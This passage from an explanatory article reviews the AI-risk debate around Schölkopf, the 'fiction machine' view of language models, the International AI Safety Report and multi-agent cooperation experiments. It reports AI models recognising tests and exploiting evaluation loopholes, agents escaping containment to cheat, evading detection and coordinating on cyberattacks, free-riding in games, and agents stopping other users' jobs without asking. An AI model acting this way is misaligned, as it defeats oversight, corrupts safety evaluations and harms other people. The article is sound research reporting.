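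Häggström points out that more attention to extinction risk could either reduce or increase attention to AI's present harms. Suppose the public has 100 units of attention for AI's dangers, 30 for extinction and 70 for present harms, and extinction then gains 20. If the total is fixed, present harms drop to 50. But if the alarm makes people take the whole subject more seriously and the total rises to 140, present harms get 90. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One tracked measures of attention and funding after the open letters and found that work on present harms had gained substantially by the end of the year, though many other events in those months may have contributed. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about extinction risk showed more support for dealing with present harms.

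*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three later, larger experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short lead texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

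The headlines about extinction did what one would expect to fears of extinction, raising the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The diversion claim predicts that they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
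| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result did not replicate in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

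*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in taking this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, but a ministry with ten officials has to decide what they work on. The ELLIS board members were thinking mainly of governments drafting rules with advice from technology companies, and a survey of the public cannot show what happened there. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

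The board may also have overestimated the effect of the extinction message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) study how to involve the public in AI policy. They conclude that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### The premises of 2023, three years later

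Häggström considers the dispute about attention secondary. He argues that effort spent on existential risk is wasted if the risk is imaginary, but that if it is real, someone has to work on it even at the expense of other problems. He thinks it is real because machines that far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control are possible, may be built fairly soon, and may pursue goals that conflict with ours unless developers take great care. The ELLIS board members' main reply was that all existing AI is narrow.

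That reply was already doubtful in 2023, when ChatGPT could translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program, an unusually wide range for a specialized system. It has become harder to defend now that companies sell agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Including consciousness in the definition of general AI does not help either, because a system could do great damage without being conscious.

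OpenAI has published a series of cases in which its own agents misbehaved, and Fortune reported on four more in October 2026 (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These incidents show that a developer can lose control of an agent's conduct on a small scale, which in 2023 was still largely a matter for thought experiments, though they are far from an uncontrolled superintelligence. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development of the most powerful models, and other company heads agreed. The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked nine researchers whether AI research should slow down. According to the center's summary, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research needed?"), support regulation and evaluation and consider the risks real but hard to measure.

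The board's list of present harms has held up better. In the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* (November 2026), Iyad Rahwan, a member of the panel behind the new AI100 report on the state of AI, describes a growing concentration of AI power, which both ELLIS texts had warned about. Another item, the fragility of large models, now looks like part of the problem that worries the other camp, because an agent that someone has fooled may delete files or send money, not just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would.

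### A machine that writes fiction

Schölkopf gave a more original reason for distrusting talk of rebellious machines in a July 2023 essay with Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher at Meta. According to Bottou's note on the essay, they began it in mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared, because he was troubled by the confusion between the actual technology and "the AI of our dreams or nightmares". *Borges and AI* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2023) proposes replacing the imagery of science fiction with that of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, one of whose stories describes a novel in which every possible turn of the plot occurs.

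They ask the reader to imagine an infinite collection of all the texts that a person could read and at least superficially understand, including those nobody has written yet. Their perfect language model is an apparatus that starts with the first few words of a text on a paper tape. It picks a random place in the collection where these words occur, adds the next word to the tape and starts again. Turning it into a chatbot requires only a special marker that hands the turn to the user, like a "send" button.

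Suppose that a collection of texts contains the words "the capital of Australia is" 100 times, followed by "Sydney" in 60 cases and "Canberra" in 40. The apparatus then prints the wrong answer with probability 0.6. It is still working correctly, because a text in which somebody makes this mistake is plausible. A larger collection would not necessarily help. If earlier words on the tape had introduced a geography teacher, fewer of the matching passages would contain the error, but only because the story had changed. Real models cannot store an infinite collection. Bottou and Schölkopf suggest that they instead learn ways to transform one text into another during training, such as changing the tense, the names or the speaker's voice. They can then apply these changes to familiar patterns to produce passages that were not in their training data.

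A chatbot produces text without intentions. If a user writes like a professor correcting a weak student, the chatbot will probably continue with a weak student's answer. If a user asks whether it is conscious, it can draw on a great deal of science fiction. So a chatbot's threat to escape is poor evidence that anything in the machine wants to escape.

The fiction machine can still do harm. If its output controls other software, it may continue a story about a rebellious AI by carrying out rebellious acts. Bottou and Schölkopf come close to saying this when they warn that a military system should not fire real missiles at imaginary threats. There is also some evidence that such stories affect how models behave. *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, as described by rhorst in *Machining Friction*, found that when invented accounts of well-behaved or badly behaved AI were added to the training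 texts, the resulting models acted accordingly in new situations. This fits the picture of a fiction machine very well.

### Making the machine tell the truth

Developers try to correct the machine with further training, using dialogues that people have written or approved, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high score. *Borges and AI* compares these developers to the Purifiers, librarians in another Borges story who destroy the books they consider worthless. Some developers want to remove hateful ideas. Many more want a useful product, such as a travel program that does not send customers to a resort that exists only in a novel. Bottou and Schölkopf think both groups are working against the nature of the machine, because blocking one path through the story leaves countless others, which users keep finding. They would prefer to build separate verification machines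 that check the stories against facts such as train timetables, much as scientists separate inventing a theory from testing it. They leave open whether alignment training could turn a fiction machine into a truthful one.

A standard result about reinforcement learning helps to judge this doubt. Suppose that training rewards good answers but also penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is then

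p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take the Australian example with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The weight of "Canberra" becomes 0.4 × e², or about 2.96, against 0.6 for "Sydney", so its probability rises from 40 to 83 per cent. But if the people who give the rewards believe that the capital is Sydney, the same training raises the wrong answer from 60 to 92 per cent.

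Truth can therefore influence training, but only as far as whoever sets the reward can recognize it. The reward is a good guide to truth for computer programs that must pass a test or mathematical proofs that software can check. In these cases, the verification machine that Bottou and Schölkopf wanted has in effect become part of the training. Contested questions of history or politics have no such test, so their doubt still largely applies there.

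Access to tools also changes how a model answers. Krishna Gummadi, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, told Hergersberg in an interview that earlier chatbots used only the knowledge stored in their networks, so they gave no answer or made one up when someone asked about current events. An agent can look up the timetable, which puts the real departure time on the tape, and a plausible continuation has to agree with it. The weak point is then the source of the information, and Hergersberg asked what happens if the tool delivers nonsense. The perfect language model is thus a fair description of a model before this later training, but only a partial description of a 2026 agent. In his 2024 talk *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou called it an idealized model and listed as an open question whether it could be used to draw conclusions about the real world.

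The essay's main concern is the power of those who control language models, not AI rebellion. If effective alignment requires companies to monitor conversations and steer the output, and if almost everyone comes to think with the help of language models, then "a power over what language models write becomes a power over what we think." The formula above shows how little this power would require, since whoever sets r(y) can favour a political opinion as easily as the name of a capital. The concern also bears on the dispute with Häggström, who argues that a dangerous AI would need no robots because it could manipulate people into acting for it. Both scenarios involve control through persuasive text, and a society could face both at once, with the machine's owners in control in the first and the machine itself in the second.

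In *The Fiction Machine*, a short article from April 2025, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) put more weight on the uses of invention. They argue that to understand a battle, we have to imagine how it would have gone if the general had decided differently or the weather had been better, and that we draw these alternatives partly from other stories we have read. Developers who try to eliminate every invention may therefore be suppressing something that intelligence needs. Such alternatives are counterfactuals, which connects the fiction machine to Schölkopf's work on causality. But anyone who has the equations of a structural causal model can check the counterfactuals computed from it, whereas a story about better weather only has to be plausible.

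### Interviews and European independence

Schölkopf's own statements are less combative than the joint texts. In *Don't chase after the Americans*, a December 2023 interview with Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, he called language models "absolutely fascinating" and a kind of distillation of human culture. He warned that people who chat with them almost as they would with a human credit them with properties they lack, and come to believe that the problem of intelligence is solved. He added that researchers had not worked out how to make computers learn what a cat is from a few examples, as a child does. He had already explained in Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019) why he thought many predictions about AI were hype. The Hector Fellow Academy's video portrait of him, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the influence of AI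 on politics and public opinion. In it Schölkopf, who is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, calls for a responsible approach and strong European research.

Schölkopf has been most definite about Europe. The interviewer for Leopoldina remarked that training a leading model cost billions and that only a few American companies could afford it. Schölkopf saw three options: building a model from scratch, for which even a Max Planck institute lacks the computing power; adapting an existing one to particular problems; or simply using the services of OpenAI or Google. He wanted Europe to produce its own innovations instead of merely running after the Americans.

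The board of ELLIS had gone further in June 2023, calling for a network of laboratories "independent of industry interests" and inviting readers to support ELLIS, which is such a network. Critics of the open letters often say that talk of superintelligence serves the interests of technology companies. The board's answer likewise served the interests of publicly funded researchers, though that does not make it wrong. Schölkopf's own idea of independence includes a role for companies. He told Leopoldina that a region needs a mix of academic research, industrial laboratories and start-ups to keep its best graduates, and that this was the purpose of Cyber Valley, the research cluster he co-founded in Tübingen. ELLIS was to connect such places across Europe, for example by giving doctoral students supervisors in two countries.

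## The International AI Safety Report and experiments on model behaviour, 2024 to 2026

Schölkopf has also advised on the International AI Safety Report, which others wrote. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, Schölkopf's co-author on the 2021 review, chairs the project. Its writers summarize the scientific evidence for governments and make no policy recommendations.

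The interim version of May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), does not list Schölkopf among its 26 senior advisers. He was a senior adviser in 2025, when the first full edition came out, and again for the second in February 2026, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two updates appeared between these editions, the *First key update* (2025) on capabilities in October and the *Second key update* (2025) on technical safeguards in November. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason for the updates in the title of an article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

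The report's senior advisers act as reviewers. In the procedure described in the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, a panel nominated by governments and international organizations, companies, and civil society groups. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, for which Bengio has ultimate responsibility. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups.

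The 24 senior advisers to the 2026 report are very unlikely to have agreed on everything. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising such predictions. Schölkopf also agreed to be an adviser, but this does not show which of the report's findings he accepts.

### What the 2026 edition found

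Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged". A model may answer expert-level mathematics questions but fail to count the objects in a picture, or get stuck after a simple mistake in a long task. Success on hard tasks therefore does not show that a system will manage an easier but unfamiliar one. Some of their figures are already out of date. In February they estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and newer models have far exceeded that.

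Safety tests have a related problem. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. This is an unusual distribution shift, because the model can detect it and change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests it misbehaves about five times, so the testers estimate a rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. Running 10,000 tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

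In *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* ("The fallacy of the protective counterforce"), Fersen (2026) summarizes the February 2026 edition as finding that existing systems lack the abilities for a comprehensive loss of control, but that the relevant abilities are advancing. Seven months later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discussed agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals nobody had specified, such as cyberattacks. These incidents make the February assessment look less reassuring.

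The edition overlaps only partly with the ten harms that the ELLIS board members put first in 2023. It has sections on manipulation, reliability and jobs, which were all on their list, and one on loss of control, which they had considered remote. But Bengio and his team narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They meant to complement broader assessments, such as one by a new United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's findings also cover human rights and the environment. Schölkopf advised on both the broader 2025 edition and this narrower one, but that doesn't show whether he changed his mind, because someone can think a risk remote and still want governments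 to have a sound summary of the evidence.

### Fishing in a shared lake

Schölkopf has taken a more direct part in safety research through experiments with Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist now in Toronto who also worked with him on CLadder and Corr2Cause. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language model agents share a resource that can run out. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

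If each of the five agents takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 11, the lake holds 90 tons in the second month, 70 in the third and only 30 in the fourth, which is not enough for five catches of 11. Restraint also benefits a selfish agent, at least if the others show it too. An agent that takes 10 tons a month gets 120 in a year, whereas five agents that empty the lake at once get 20 each.

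A run counts as a survival if the resource lasts twelve months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 per cent), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent, GPT-4-turbo with 40, Qwen-110B with 20 and GPT-4 with 6.7. Eight other models in the main comparison never survived, and most of them exhausted the resource in the first month. If we treat the runs as independent, GPT-4o's true survival rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent, so the order of the top three models means little. The gap between those three and the models that failed every time is much too large to be due to chance.

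The weaker models seem to have failed mainly because they did not work out the consequences of their catches, and less because of greed. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest without a group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on such questions also kept the resource going longer. Discussion also helped, as the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent without it. Adding a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

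The researchers also tried an idea from moral philosophy called universalization, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory instead of asking the question directly. The sentence said that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and it gave the sustainable limit. Survival time rose by four months on average. But the sentence contained the result of a calculation that many models got wrong, so we can't tell whether the moral idea or the number helped. A further test could give some agents the number alone. Curvo and Dragomir (2025) repeated the experiment in their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Large models cooperated with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it, as we would expect if the sentence mainly supplied the missing arithmetic.

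### Free riding in public goods games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Schölkopf also co-authored, the agents contribute to a common pool instead of taking from one. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the seven. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. But an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. If one agent contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, it ends up with 20 + 1.6 × 120/7, or about 47.4 tokens, and the others have about 27.4 each.

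Before contributing, the agents choose between two groups, and only members of one can reward or punish each other. They receive 20 extra tokens for this purpose. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so if each of the six others spends one token to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 18, more than the 15.4 it gained by not contributing. In an earlier experiment with people, almost everyone eventually moved to the group with sanctions, and the average contribution was 18.3 tokens.

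The researchers counted contributions of five tokens or fewer as free riding:

| Model | Type | Mean contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | conventional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | conventional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
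| o3-mini, low setting | reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, contributed less than every conventional model. But the paper's title overstates what the table shows. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in OpenAI's training may explain the difference. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at its high setting. And when o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution rose.

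o1-mini's explanations for its choices read like a game theory textbook, in which contributing nothing is the standard solution for a self-interested player. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for, so the model may have adopted the aim that usually goes with such a game. That would fit Bottou and Schölkopf's view of language models as fiction machines. But o1-mini's behaviour stayed much the same when the researchers changed the parameters or presented the game as a story, so the exact wording was probably not the cause.

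Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), again including Schölkopf, gave such games a moral setting in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. In one game, the model plays the head of an AI company who can gain an advantage by violating users' privacy. Suppose there are 100 new users a month. Two companies that respect privacy get 50 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival 25, and if both do, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. In any one month, a company therefore gains more users by violating privacy, whatever its rival does. Across all the moral settings, the share of ethical choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3 to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more than in the same games without a moral setting. Two of the three reasoning models had the lowest shares of ethical choices, but the third, o3-mini, had a larger share than two conventional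 models.

Newer reasoning models do not seem to free-ride by default. In the experiments reported in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the choices of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 depended mostly on how the other player behaved. In a game where cooperating was best for each player, these models cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models.

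Models have been less successful at enforcing cooperation. In the public goods game they mostly used rewards, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes small models that punished generous contributors more than other players. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size.

### From games to working agents

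Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let newer models write laws for GovSim's fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. He also changed the rules so that an agent drops out if it catches too little and has no savings. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for everyone, the laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed expelling a member but then voted against it. In a controlled comparison, the same expulsion law passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only later. A single sentence in the prompt could raise agents' willingness to remove themselves from 2.5 to 91 per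 cent. Given such large effects, it makes little sense to report a model's rate of cooperation without saying how the experimenters presented the choice.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, object that GovSim and similar studies measure points in a game and do not resemble real use, where each agent works for a different person. Their own 77 scenarios are also simulated, but the agents use software tools to do plausible office work. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Teams with one Opus 5 agent per researcher achieved 30 per cent, even though the agents could message each other.

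Many agents did nothing at all. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Greed was not the main problem. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

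Games like GovSim are useful because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Removing discussion from GovSim increased overuse, which showed that discussion mattered in that game. Whether it matters elsewhere is a question of out-of-distribution generalization, and *Worse Together* reports a case where the result did not carry over. In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could not message each other handled 81 per cent of urgent patients successfully, against 69.5 per cent for teams that could. Unlike the fishery, the clinic had shared patient notes.

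Another limitation is that GovSim's standard groups consist of copies of one model. Copies that receive the same information tend to make the same choice, so asking "What if everybody does that?" comes close to predicting what the group will do. This similarity can also make it harder for agents to coordinate. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests well to get eight jobs done. With one model, they completed 6 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, whereas giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

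Cooperation also counts as good in these games because nobody outside the group is affected. The agents in Bengio's account cooperated on attacks against other people's computers. A model with high GovSim scores could still do this, and one that is better at reaching agreement with its copies might even be more dangerous. The experiments are best used to find ways groups of agents can fail, which developers can then look for in real systems. They do not measure how often such failures happen in use.

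### Safety research at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

Maksym Andriushchenko, the specialist in AI safety and alignment at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which Schölkopf directs, had a larger part in the 2026 report than Schölkopf. As one of three chapter leads, he oversaw the sections on what general-purpose AI can do now and what it may be able to do by 2030. The writers consider three paths plausible until then: progress slows for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

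In its summary of the report, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen attributes the recent gains partly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the answers. This may help explain why abilities are so uneven, since it is hard to write a program that checks whether an agent has treated other people's agents fairly.
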